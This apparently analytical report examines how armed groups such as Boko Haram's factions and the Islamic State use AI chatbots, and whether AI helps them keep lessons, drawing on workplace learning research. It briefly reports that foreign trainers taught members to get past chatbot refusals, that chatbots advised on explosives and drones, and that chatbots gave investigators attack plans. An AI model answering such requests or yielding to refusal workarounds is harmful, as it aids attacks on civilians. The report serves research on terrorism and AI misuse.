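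On a scale of 0 to 10, novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The interview-based guide reduced the gap to 0.43, and the guide based on the recorded exchanges closed it. A guide the model wrote without any exchanges did no better than the interview-based one, so the improvement came from the records. Novices using the guide based on the exchanges wrote warmer replies than those using the interview-based guide, but not significantly more useful ones. GPT-4o also graded the replies, although the team compared a sample of its scores with those of eight experienced tutors.

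Tutoring by text leaves a complete record of what the expert did, but the use of many other skills does not. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for AI assistants that share what they have stored about their users' work, borrows a division of tacit knowledge into three kinds. AI memory can begin to capture the kind that comes up when people work and talk together, such as the reasons for a decision. It cannot capture bodily skill or the knowledge that a community holds collectively. On this view, an assistant could have stored the Provisional IRA engineers' reasons for changing a mortar, but not their manual skill.

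Research on AI as a store of company knowledge is at an early stage. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) describes a shared library of company procedures, extracted from PDF documents and managed by people, that AI agents consult while they work. In a trial on purchasing, the agents seemed to follow company rules better, but nobody has tested the library in a large, realistic setting. *Development of a LLM-Based Organizational Activity Awareness System with Self-Refining Prompts* (Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that asked team members about their progress and shared the answers as reports. After continued use, members understood one another's projects better, though the researchers call the findings preliminary and want larger samples. So far, the evidence that AI works as an adviser is much stronger than the evidence that it works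 as an organization's memory.

Members may also not want to put what they know into that memory. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) points out that the organization controls any know-how an assistant retains from a worker. Workers already hide knowledge from colleagues, and recent research links this to fear of being replaced by AI. A specialist in an armed group could have the same fear, and could also worry that a record of what he knows would help to convict him.

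### Do people learn less when they lean on AI?

The outages suggest that support workers learned from their assistant, but several experiments suggest that people often learn less when they have one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 354 people to solve 15 fraction problems and gave 191 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that would supply the solution to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The people who had used it did worse and were less persistent than those who had practiced alone.

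*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares experiments on how AI help affects learning. Across trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved immediate results but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Shen and Tamkin found that professional software engineers who used AI to learn a new programming library scored 17 percent lower on a quiz than those who learned without it, and didn't finish significantly faster. Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

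Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised experiment with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. This pattern fits the other results, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway.

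*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86, but weaker solvers may have asked more often. The study also found that people's performance with AI overstated what they could do without it, which is probably a more robust result.

The support workers who relied most on their assistant seemed to learn the most, most likely because they found out quickly whether its advice worked. For months, they sent suggested replies and saw how customers responded. By contrast, someone who asks for the answer to a fraction problem sees only the answer. If this explanation is right, people learn from an assistant when they test its advice and notice the result, but learn little when it does the task for them.

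Companies rarely lose access to an assistant, but armed groups may lose it routinely, because a provider can close their account, the internet can fail or carrying a phone can become dangerous. A group that had relied on an assistant for its thinking would then be less capable than it had seemed. Still, a group may not need every member to understand an answer if it can look the answer up again. In RAND's terms, the group's knowledge would no longer depend on particular people, but it would depend on a tool that someone else might control.

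### Volunteers in a war zone

Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network of more than 700 local groups with over 26,000 volunteers, have much less office space, electricity and legal help than companies do. They provide food, medical help and shelter in a war that began in April 2023, and they are named after the WhatsApp chat rooms where they first organized. The volunteers are civilians, and they resemble armed groups only in that they work in scattered teams, with little money and in danger from people with guns.

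Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 89 of these volunteers and then interviewed 15 for *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*. Of those surveyed, 55 percent used AI in their relief work, most often for translation, data analysis and social media posts. Nearly all the users worked on their own phones.

The volunteers turned to AI when the war kept them from reaching a doctor, an engineer or a colleague, so they had nobody to check its answers. One volunteer was inspecting solar panels at a dialysis center without a measuring tape and doubted he could return. He used Google's Gemini to assess from photographs whether shadows would fall on the panels. When he mentioned this to the engineer in charge, the engineer said he had already taken it into account. In the survey, 65 percent agreed that AI was useful in their fast-paced work, but only 42 percent agreed that its information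 was usually accurate.

The assistants' lack of local knowledge was a bigger problem than gaps in their general knowledge. One volunteer said a project's cost could change within a week because prices and exchange rates were so unstable. Another used AI to organize material but would not use it to decide what a community needed, because "AI does not know the actual situation." A more capable model would not solve this, since some of what the volunteers needed to know was not written down anywhere.

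Fewer than half of those surveyed had a stable enough internet connection or could charge their devices whenever they needed to. For some, having a device was dangerous. A volunteer who had worked on the front line said that "having a phone was itself a crime" there, since armed men searched phones for signs of support for the other side. Others used AI but tried not to give it names, budgets or lists of the people they helped. Three volunteers who described such limits also described work that seemed to involve uploading names, numbers or original records, although they may have removed identifying details first.

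Some volunteers partly made up for poor access by using a colleague's account, and better-connected members did tasks for others. The person with the connection did not always know the area or have responsibility for checking the result.

The study provides less evidence about whether the network learned. The researchers sorted 217 interview passages by topic, and only one concerned turning meeting records into documents the organization could reuse. That doesn't measure how common the practice is, but it suggests that the volunteers used AI mainly for daily work. The researchers recruited through existing contacts, and the sample probably underrepresents people in the worst conditions. All but one interviewee declined to show their screens, so Ali and colleagues could not check how well the tools performed.

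### What the gains depend on

The gains in companies depended on many recorded cases, quick and honest feedback, stable tasks, a working internet connection and the freedom to write things down. Armed groups rarely have all of these.

Most groups lack the recorded cases. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed 3 million chats, and even then the assistant offered no suggestions on topics with too few examples. It saved the most time on moderately rare problems, which the archive covered but most workers had not mastered. Most terrorist groups carry out ten attacks or fewer. Newer models can work with fewer examples, as the 320 tutoring exchanges show, and a large insurgency or cartel might have that many for routine activities such as recruiting or collecting money. But each tutoring exchange paired a novice's reply with an expert's, and few groups would have anything similar.

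Armed groups often learn quickly from the news whether an attack succeeded, but the news seldom explains why one failed. The people who know may be dead or in prison, and those who return have reason to blame somebody else. Alibaba had complete records, yet customer ratings alone gave a misleading picture. A group with a few secondhand reports is more likely to reinforce a mistake, especially if its assistant agrees with whatever the user already believes.

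The software company's products and customers' questions changed little during the study, and the researchers warn that an assistant could promote outdated practices where things change fast. Armed groups mostly lack this stability in fighting, because their opponents deliberately make their methods outdated. They do have it in office work, since translation, bookkeeping and writing announcements are much the same in an armed group as anywhere else.

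Groups in cities usually have an internet connection, while those in remote areas or under close surveillance may not. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, work without internet access but still require a suitable device and electricity, neither of which Sudan's volunteers could count on.

Freedom to write things down is probably the hardest condition for a clandestine group to meet. The software company and Alibaba routinely recorded every chat without endangering the people who typed them, but a similar archive could expose everyone in a clandestine group. Groups that control territory can keep records more freely, and armies, which have formal lessons-learned systems, can do so more freely still.

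Some uses of AI require more of these conditions than others. Procter & Gamble's employees improved their proposals with a general chatbot, an hour's training and no archive of past cases. An armed group can seek similar help, within the limits of what the assistant will answer. It would have much more trouble copying the software company, whose assistant passed on the experience of the company's best people, because someone would first have to record a large amount of that experience honestly.

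## How do armed groups use AI assistants today?

Until the summer of 2026, researchers knew mostly about the propaganda that armed groups made with AI, because outsiders can find it online. In June 2025 GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremism and technology, described AI use by terrorist groups in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication". One of its examples was a Nigerian group that used AI to edit videos and written messages.

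A year later, on July 10, 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a very different account of the same group, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. The title quotes a former commander. Former members told her that the group ran special teams to ask chatbots questions, and that it used the answers before, during and after attacks. Her study is the most detailed public evidence of an armed group's use of AI assistants, but nearly all of it rests on what former members remember.

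### Twenty-seven former members

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million. Juelich studied the movement's two rival factions, JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's global network.

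Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, so some of them had been in a position to see how the group used AI. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost ten years, but getting people to talk still took a lot of trust building, she says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 story.

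Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates her interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, apparently confusing the interviews with the period the members talked about. Most interviewees described events from 2023 and 2024, and only one could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a report by the news agency AFP. They were therefore recalling events from several months to three years earlier. They would probably remember that foreigners had turned up with laptops, but few could repeat exactly what a chatbot had answered.

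### Foreign trainers

*Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a training session held in 2023 or 2024. A former commander recalled dozens of members sitting around a big screen while foreigners, whom they called "the white guys", taught them to use chatbots. He had never seen OpenAI's logo before. Chow says the trainers probably came from the Islamic State's network.

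Former ISWAP members told Juelich that foreign operatives held repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The Islamic State also taught online, supplied laptops and paid for subscriptions. JAS received training too, through different jihadist contacts. Between them, the two factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

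If these dates are right, the training began within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That is fast for groups that usually wait for others to prove a method, although the Islamic State had already tried the tools and its affiliate was copying something that seemed to work. Sending people was probably more effective than sending a manual, because people learn what to ask a chatbot, and when to distrust its answers, partly through practice.

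The chatbots refused some requests, but former members described the restrictions as manageable. Trainers taught selected users to get past refusals, so the group learned and passed on this skill as it did others.

### A team that asks on everyone's behalf

Both factions set up AI units, teams of five to 20 people who worked behind the front line and put questions to AI assistants on behalf of others. The units turned the answers into advice for commanders, trained commanders to use AI, and managed accounts on several platforms. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they sent questions to a commander or to the unit and got answers back the same way. Leaders limited access to trusted, trained people so that they could supervise how the tools were used, according to Small Wars Journal.

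This arrangement avoids some of the problems that Sudan's volunteers faced. Only a few people need a device, electricity and an internet connection, and they can work somewhere safer than the front. It also suits a secretive organization, because fewer members handle devices that might give them away.

The drawback is that the person typing the question was often not there when the problem came up, and might be repeating what a commander heard from a fighter. Details can be lost each time the problem is described to someone else, and the fighter can't easily correct a misunderstanding.

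The units could also store lessons. A team that advises many commanders can notice when two of them have the same problem, and it could reuse the first answer. But Juelich's interviewees described the units mainly as advisers and trainers, not as record keepers. According to HSToday, the capability no longer depends on any single member, because the factions have organized people, devices, payments and rules around it. This meets RAND's test for organizational knowledge, but what the factions have retained is how to consult a chatbot. The lessons from a particular attack may still be known to only one commander. The capability also depends on contacts abroad and on companies that can close the accounts.

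When leaders restrict who may use an assistant, they probably also influence what it is asked. A fighter who doubts the war cannot use the unit with access to think through those doubts, and a unit that answers to commanders has good reason to ask only about tactics.

### Before, during and after an attack

One former member told Juelich that whenever people did not clearly understand something, "they would ask the AI." Before attacks, they asked it to identify captured military equipment, explain faults in weapons and suggest improvements to explosive devices. They also asked about logistics and keeping operations secret. Some said this had made the group's bombs more powerful, or less dangerous to its own members. Others said AI had helped them build better armed drones.

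Much of this was ordinary troubleshooting. Juelich describes AI as an "operational assistant" in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), and says members understood that they could ask it about anything. Some questions, such as how to repair a vehicle, would have been harmless from anyone else, while others, such as those about explosives, were the kind that AI companies try to block.

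The group already had the internet, experienced commanders and foreign experts. Juelich told AFP that chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. A chatbot can respond to a user's description of a problem that a manual's author didn't anticipate. Members still had to practice. Fighters who asked AI how to jump motorcycles over the army's trenches, for example, had to rehearse repeatedly before they could do it in an attack.

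One former fighter explained the appeal by saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The Provisional IRA's accidents with mortars showed the danger of trial and error, and an assistant that rules out even a few bad ideas could reduce the number of members who die while learning. But its answers may not be accurate, and a confident wrong answer about explosives can also kill. Juelich's interviews would tend to miss the worst failures, because she could not interview members who died after following bad advice.

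Former members also said that they used AI during operations to adjust tactics. This use is the hardest to picture because most fighters could not consult a chatbot themselves. They would have had to get a question to someone with an account and receive the answer while the fight was still going on. Commanders trained to use AI may have been able to get answers faster.

Reviews after attacks matter most for organizational learning. Members described asking AI what had gone wrong and how to do better next time. One said the group once sent 200 fighters because it had plenty of them, and 60 were killed. He said AI helped the group learn that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense, and learn more about coordinating small units.

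This is a rare description of an armed group interpreting a failure, the step that RAND's researchers found least written about. It covers an attack with heavy losses, an explanation and a change in later practice. However, it is hard to know what the chatbot contributed. Losing 30 percent of a force would make most commanders reconsider even without a chatbot, the advantages of small units are well known, and the foreign trainers could have made the same suggestion. The chatbot may have supplied the idea, or it may have given commanders a respectable reason to accept what their own fighters were already telling them.

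Such a review also depends on the memory and honesty of whoever survived the attack, and it is more likely to correct a tactic than to expose a bad commander.

### How much weight the accounts can bear

People who have left an armed group may exaggerate its sophistication to interest a researcher, or to excuse their own part in it. These accounts are more credible because former members of both factions described dedicated units, even though the factions are rivals and got their training through different contacts. With about two interviews per person, Juelich could also return to earlier answers. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that the findings supported her own research, which shows terrorists using AI to conduct surveillance, choose targets and get basic bomb-making guidance. She also said that the interviews were "not perfect" on their own and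 would be more useful alongside other intelligence.

The evidence is strongest on how the group organized its use of AI, because a commander would know whether a unit existed, who belonged to it and who could ask it questions. The evidence on results is much weaker. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

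ASIS International quotes the report as saying that several AI-related improvements together "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites. A more cautious reading fits the published testimony better, since former members talked about stronger bombs, smaller units and repaired weapons.

The lack of a comparison is a bigger problem than the lack of a measurement. The chatbots arrived together with foreign trainers, new laptops, money and continuing advice from the Islamic State, any of which could have made the group more effective. If attacks improved after 2023, a count of attacks alone could not separate the effect of the chatbots from the effect of the other support.

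A better test might be possible, modeled on Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of support workers. ISWAP's trainers, like the software company in that study, did not reach everyone at once. A researcher who knew which commanders attended which session could compare the record of each commander's fighters before and after. The researcher would still have to account for the fact that leaders probably picked their best commanders first, and Nigeria's army might not share the necessary records.

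Boko Haram may also be a poor guide to other groups. Juelich describes it as one of the most adaptable armed groups, so her case has the same bias as RAND's five cases. Boko Haram had camps that trainers could visit and a foreign patron that paid for subscriptions, while a small cell hiding in a city usually has neither.

Finally, most of the AI use described in the interviews took place in 2024. Models have since become far more capable, which could make them more useful to the group, but AI companies say that their safeguards have also improved a great deal. Juelich did not test whether the group's methods would still work. Safeguards clearly still fail in some cases, since Juelich notes that US government investigators reported in November 2026 that four leading chatbots had given them viable attack plans. But that test does not show what Boko Haram can get from chatbots today.

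### Guides and workshops for supporters

Unlike Boko Haram's commanders, who were taught in person, most supporters of the Islamic State have to rely on what it publishes. On April 15, 2025, one of its media arms, the Qimam Electronic Foundation, released a guide in English and Arabic called "A Guide to AI Tools and Their Dangers". *AI Through the Lens of ISIS*, a post by ActiveFence, a company that sells online safety services, describes the guide as a mix of instruction and ideology with only a thin account of the technology.

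Islamic State Khorasan, the branch based in Afghanistan, has also published guidance that endorses AI. Experts see this as a change of view because the branch had earlier expressed skepticism about new technologies, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The group revised a belief as well as a method, but the belief concerned tools rather than goals, so the change falls well short of the double-loop learning that Goerzig found in the Gamaa Islamiya.

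The title of the Qimam guide suggests that enthusiasm for AI assistants and suspicion of them go together, and armed groups have good reason for both. A chatbot can help people who have no experts, but it usually belongs to a company that can read what they type and report it. Boko Haram's leaders responded by limiting access, whereas a media arm can't control what its readers do and can only warn them about the risk.

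Supporters also advise one another on which AI tools have fewer restrictions. James Stevenson, a security researcher who studies extremists' use of AI, counts this as one form of that use. Such advice spreads quickly, but it is weak evidence of what anyone can do. People who recommend a tool may never have used it for anything serious, and those who have used it for an attack have good reason to keep quiet.

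There is less evidence about al-Qaeda than about the Islamic State. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reports that members of the US House of Representatives learned that both groups had held AI workshops for supporters. The Boko Haram interviews also describe the Islamic State sending instructors and equipment to an affiliate. The evidence may differ because al-Qaeda is more cautious, or only because nobody has interviewed former members of its affiliates in the same way.

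### Lone attackers and criminals

Police have found AI use most often in plots by individuals. The analysts Broekaert and Webber found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of their work, plotters used AI to learn faster, do research, visualize scenarios and get interactive guidance. The increase is partly expected, because more people, including plotters, are using chatbots and investigators now know to look for the chats. It doesn't show that AI caused more plots.

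On January 1, 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information already public on the internet. In May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Only the attackers died, so neither could use what he had learned again.

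These cases provide little evidence about organizational learning because no group was there to review what had happened or improve on it. The police were best placed to learn from the chats, since they could read what the attackers had asked. In Boko Haram, the knowledge went to a unit that continued to exist afterward. When AI assistants help isolated individuals, the danger is more competent first attempts, but an organization can also use each attempt to improve the next one.

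Cybercriminals have gone further in delegating work to AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. An agent suits this kind of crime because the whole job takes place on computers. Hacking also provides the quick feedback that helped support workers learn, since an intruder usually knows within minutes whether an attempt has worked, and the computer records each step. Armed groups that plant bombs get slower and less reliable feedback, so hackers' progress is a poor guide to theirs.

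The evidence on drug cartels is much thinner. A large cartel has plenty of office work that suits a general chatbot, but it can also afford to hire a chemist, an accountant or a programmer, so a chatbot may fill fewer gaps for it than for a poor insurgency. For now, this is a guess about how chatbots would help cartels rather than a finding about what cartels do.

### The case for skepticism

In May 2026, two months before Juelich's study appeared, the terrorism researchers Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin examined whether generative AI would fundamentally change terrorism. Writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, they concluded that it brings gains in efficiency and scale, but that there is limited evidence of greater operational capability. They accept that technology can transform terrorism, pointing out that television brought the spectacle of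 attacks into people's homes and that digital technology from the 1990s onward allowed loosely organized networks to achieve global reach. Helping a group do its existing work faster looks modest by comparison.

Thomas Hegghammer, who studies jihadist movements, goes further and sees no operational need for AI. His argument is serious because most terrorists stick to simple, familiar attacks. Most plots fail because it is hard to find reliable people, raise money and avoid the police. An assistant that explains things well does not remove any of these obstacles, and using one may leave another trail for investigators.

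In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticize the habit of portraying violent extremists as swift and skilled users of every new tool. Broekaert also helped document the rise in plots involving AI, so she evidently sees no contradiction between reporting that terrorists use a technology and doubting that it transforms them. CSIS, which has also criticized speculative worst cases, expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

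If the former Boko Haram members are telling the truth, jihadist use of AI is not mainly for propaganda, and at least one movement has adopted it quickly. Their testimony also suggests that the group's leaders see an operational need for AI, contrary to the claim that armed groups have none, because they created special teams, assigned trusted people to them and paid for AI accounts.

Boko Haram's leaders could be wrong about how much AI helped them. Companies also buy software that does not make them more productive, and the leaders had less information to judge by than most companies do. Their enthusiasm shows that they wanted the tools, but it is weak evidence that the tools helped. Even Alibaba's customer ratings overstated what AI had done.

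The interviews also do not refute the main conclusion of Glazzard and his coauthors. Former members spoke of improving what the group already did, and their hopes of doing more were not realized. Some said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI was conventional. Graig Klein, a terrorism scholar at Leiden University, reaches a similar conclusion from the new evidence. In *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (Leiden University, 2026), he calls AI a "force multiplier" that makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism.

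The skeptics' distinction between efficiency and capability is less helpful for studying how groups learn. A group that loses fewer members in each attack keeps more of its experienced people, who carry much of what it knows. A group that solves technical problems faster can try again sooner. Neither gain gives the group a new weapon, but both could make it better at using its existing weapons over several years, though only if it retained what it learned.

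The distinction also depends on who is asking. A better explanation saves time for a faction with experienced bomb-makers and foreign advisers, but it could decide whether an attempt works at all for a beginner with nobody to ask. Boko Haram is a poor case for detecting new capability because it already had so much. A clearer test would be a weak group that gained access to AI but not new trainers, money or equipment, and whose attacks researchers could follow before and after.

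## Why do groups lose lessons, and would AI help them remember?

A chatbot's answer may help a commander today, but his group has learned from it only if others can still use it after he is gone. Ordinary organizations often fail to retain knowledge this way. In *Organizational Forgetting*, the management scholar Linda Argote (2013) writes that this happens partly because people leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete and ties between colleagues weaken. Armed groups have the same problems, and their enemies try to make them worse.

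### How lessons disappear

Losing a specialist often does a group the most damage. Daniel Byman, in *Do Targeted Killings Work?*, a 2006 essay on Israel's campaign against Palestinian groups, notes that skilled terrorists are scarce. Bomb makers, trainers and forgers need many months, if not years, to become good at their work. A group may find a new recruit quickly, but the recruit will lack the specialist's skill. An arrest can hurt a group more than a death, because police can question a prisoner and use his answers to find others.

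To limit that damage, groups keep their cells apart so that a prisoner can't betray people he has never met. This also keeps members of different cells from teaching one another. If the police break up a cell that has solved a problem, other cells may have to solve it again. Pressure from the state isolates people further. Byman describes Palestinian leaders who kept moving and hid their locations to avoid Israeli strikes, which reduced the flow of information in their organizations.

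Members also destroy records, or never make them, because a notebook can lead the police to everyone named in it. Even the Islamic State, which kept a lot of paperwork, usually passed on the results of suicide attacks in WhatsApp and Telegram chats. Chats were fast and left no paper trail, but a lesson in a chat is easily lost when someone deletes the messages or loses the phone.

Leaders never learn of some failures, because even members who return from a failed operation may be afraid to speak. *The Leader of ISIS is Dead, but Are Targeted Killings Effective?* (Klein, 2022) describes how groups hunt for spies after losing senior members. The Islamic State executed at least 43 alleged spies between April and June 2016, after a series of American drone strikes. At such a time, a member whose mission has failed has a strong reason to blame bad luck, since leaders might take a mistake for sabotage.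 Nobody knows how many failures members hide, because researchers can't detect the well-hidden ones either.

### How fast do firms forget?

The usual learning curve assumes that experience counts forever, so that the thousandth airplane benefits from all 999 before it. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, tested this on American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. They replaced the running total of output with a stock of knowledge that can shrink:

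Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

Here Kₜ is the yard's knowledge after month t, qₜ is what it built that month, and λ is the share of last month's knowledge that survives. If λ is 1, the yard forgets nothing and K is simply everything it has ever built. Argote and colleagues estimated a λ of about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have about 3 percent of its knowledge left after a year (0.75¹²). A yard that kept building would not gain much from its distant past either. With steady output, K settles at

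K = q/(1 − λ)

which is only four months' worth of production.

Forgetting seems to be much slower in some industries. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (2015) covers 2,732 quality initiatives at 295 suppliers to a carmaker. Each year the suppliers lost about 16 percent of their quality gains from experience and 13 percent of those from deliberate improvement projects. By the same arithmetic, a supplier with steady output would keep about six years' worth of experience. Anupam Agrawal, one of the researchers, told the Illinois News Bureau that forgetting happens in nearly every industry and that firms have to correct course every so often.

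Some economists think researchers have exaggerated how much organizations forget. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?* summarizes work by Morris Kleiner and two colleagues, who argue that simpler causes can explain the drops in productivity once researchers have more detailed data and a fuller model of production. For example, a shipyard might slow down because steel arrived late, and researchers whose model left out deliveries would mistake this for forgetting.

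Researchers also found no link between the shipyards' productivity and the number of workers who left. That is surprising if organizations forget mainly because people take their knowledge with them. Perhaps the yards had divided the work into simple jobs that newcomers could learn quickly. Losing one person should matter much more to an armed group that relies on two or three experts.

These rates don't transfer directly to armed groups. A clandestine group may go months without an attack, so its members get less practice than shipbuilders to make up for what they forget. In the space launch industry, organizations remembered lessons from failures longer than lessons from successes, so a group whose members conceal failures may also lose its best lessons.

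### The decline of the Islamic State's weapons in Mosul

The Islamic State captured Mosul, in northern Iraq, in June 2014 and held most of the city until 2017. It relied heavily on suicide attacks but could still learn from them, because it gave the bomber as small a role as possible and so lost less knowledge when the bomber died. A coordinator followed each attack from a distance and reported the result to commanders. The people who gathered intelligence, moved supplies and built the vehicles stayed behind and could work on the next attack.

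Thirteen Iraqis, among them army engineers, intelligence officers and doctors, described this system in interviews in 2021. None had belonged to the group, and people who fight an enemy may overrate it, but captured documents support much of what they said. A committee ran the workshops and kept their staff out of combat. Experienced workers trained new ones on the job, and experts filmed lessons for people in other provinces. Another committee set written standards and in August 2016 ordered every workshop to follow them. CBS News' *Scale of ISIS' weapons production revealed as it loses ground* reported that investigators from Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, found quality control and inventory management on an industrial scale.

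By the following spring, this system was breaking down. Iraqi forces had retaken most of the city, and the American officers advising them told James Clark what the soldiers were finding (*See The Suicide Tractors And DIY Rounds ISIS Lost In Mosul*, 2017). Major Kevin Ryan, an intelligence officer, said that most of the recovered ammunition was poorly made because the people who knew how to make it had died or fled. Colonel Patrick Work said that the group's once-skilled mortar force was "in shambles" and that most of its suicide bombs no longer damaged their targets.

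Broekaert and Clarke attribute the decline mainly to the deaths of skilled engineers, but that was probably one of several causes. Airstrikes had destroyed workshops and the advancing army had cut supply lines, so even the best engineer would have had little to work with. The Iraqi army had also learned to stop vehicle bombs with obstacles and anti-tank weapons, so the same bomb that failed in 2017 might have succeeded in 2014. Kleiner's objection that poor results can have causes other than forgetting therefore applies here too.

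The group also kept inventing while the quality of its weapons fell. In April 2017 the Combating Terrorism Center's *Defeat by Annihilation* described new ways of combining car bombs with drones in the dense inner city, although Iraqi forces outfought the group. The group later applied lessons from Mosul in Syria, so it had evidently retained much of what it knew, but its members in Mosul could no longer use that knowledge. Manuals, films and written standards were not enough to maintain quality once the group had lost its experienced people, workshops and supplies there.

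### What happens when states kill or arrest specialists

Research on targeted killing is mostly about what happens after a state kills a group's leader, and its results are mixed. Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism* summarizes research by Anouk Rigterink, who compared strikes that killed leaders with strikes that missed them. Attacks increased after leaders died, especially in centralized groups. The journalist Andrew Cockburn (2026), in *No More Mr. Nice Iranian Guy*, describes a secret US Army study of several hundred killings of insurgent leaders in Iraq, in which nearby attacks rose by an average of 40 percent. However, Wilner (2010), in *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan*, found that the Taliban became less professional and less successful after losing four leaders.

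Skill may decline even when the number of attacks rises. By Byman's count, Hamas carried out 34 attacks in 2002 and 179 in 2005, but deaths per attack fell from 5.4 to 0.11. Byman attributes the fall to Israel killing and arresting experienced members faster than Hamas could train new ones. In the 1980s, Israel had killed Hezbollah's leaders slowly enough for the group to prepare successors.

The Hamas figures are hard to interpret, though, as Byman acknowledges. During the same years, Israel built a barrier around much of the West Bank, sent troops into Palestinian areas and made many more arrests, so some attackers may have been unable to reach a crowded target. If Hamas also turned to kinds of attack that usually kill fewer people, the average would have fallen without any loss of skill. Kirchofer's *Targeted Killings and Compellence* lists several studies that found the killings had no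 effect on violence.

Rich Davis, who studied the same campaign, thinks the target's role matters. According to Ziemke (2017), in *Coalition Activities and Terrorism*, Davis found that the number and deadliness of suicide attacks fell most when Israel reached "further up the production line", to the people who organized and equipped bombers. Novices took over from veterans, and Hamas spent more of its effort protecting itself. Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer suggest that efforts at reconciliation, rather than killings, might explain the decline.

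The death of a specialist does not always stop a group. In 1996 Israel killed Yahya Ayyash, a Hamas bomb-maker known as "the Engineer" for his skill. Hamas responded with four suicide attacks that killed 48 people. Other members evidently knew enough to continue without him, much as the Provisional IRA's mortar engineers continued after losing their director.

Comparing units within a single organization is more useful, because it removes many of the differences between groups. *Killing Range* (Gill, Horgan and colleagues, 2013) compares the Provisional IRA's brigades. Brigades with more technical expertise killed fewer civilians and more of their intended targets with their bombs. When the security forces killed members of a brigade, its bombs killed fewer people overall, but the brigade became more likely to kill at least one civilian in a given year. This is consistent with a loss of skill,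 although the members killed were not all technicians and the brigade may also have become more reckless.

Klein's review also supports this, since the quality of attacks tends to fall most after the deaths of mid-level members, who often have practical skills and train others. He also finds that older and larger groups recover more easily, presumably because more people know each job. The national security site War on the Rocks has published a skeptical argument that a militant leader's successor may be no worse, just as a company's new manager may be better than the old one, though a skilled bomb maker may take longer to replace. Few of the studies separate specialists from leaders, so the case for targeting specialists is plausible but far from proven.

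### General knowledge from outside the group

An assistant might reduce these losses in two ways. It could supply general knowledge, such as how to keep accounts or how an engine works. It could also store what the group itself has learned, such as why a particular attack failed or which supplier cheats. An assistant may be good at one of these without being much use for the other.

General knowledge is easier to keep because it also exists outside the group. If police arrest the only member who can translate documents or manage money, the rest can still ask a chatbot for help. The Procter & Gamble experiment suggests that a chatbot can partly replace a missing colleague, at least on written work.

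The main benefit of AI to these groups might be faster training of replacements. Suppose a group needs ten specialists, loses one each month and takes a year to train a new one. It needs about 12 people in training to replace its losses (one loss a month times 12 months of training). If an assistant cut training to eight months, the group would need eight trainees. Reducing losses by a third would lower the number of trainees by the same amount.

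Nobody has measured whether AI shortens training in an armed group. The support workers at the software company learned faster with an assistant, but they practiced on real customers all day, and a trainee in an armed group gets far less practice.

In Mosul, the Islamic State had manuals in Arabic, Russian, English and French but still ended up with poorly made ammunition. An AI assistant can answer questions that a manual does not, but it can't provide the workshop, materials or years of experience that the fighters there lacked. It would help more when a group has lost someone who works mostly with text, such as a translator or an accountant.

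Arrests cannot remove a chatbot's general knowledge, but the group can still lose access to the chatbot, and by then its members may have let their own skills weaken.

### The group's own experience

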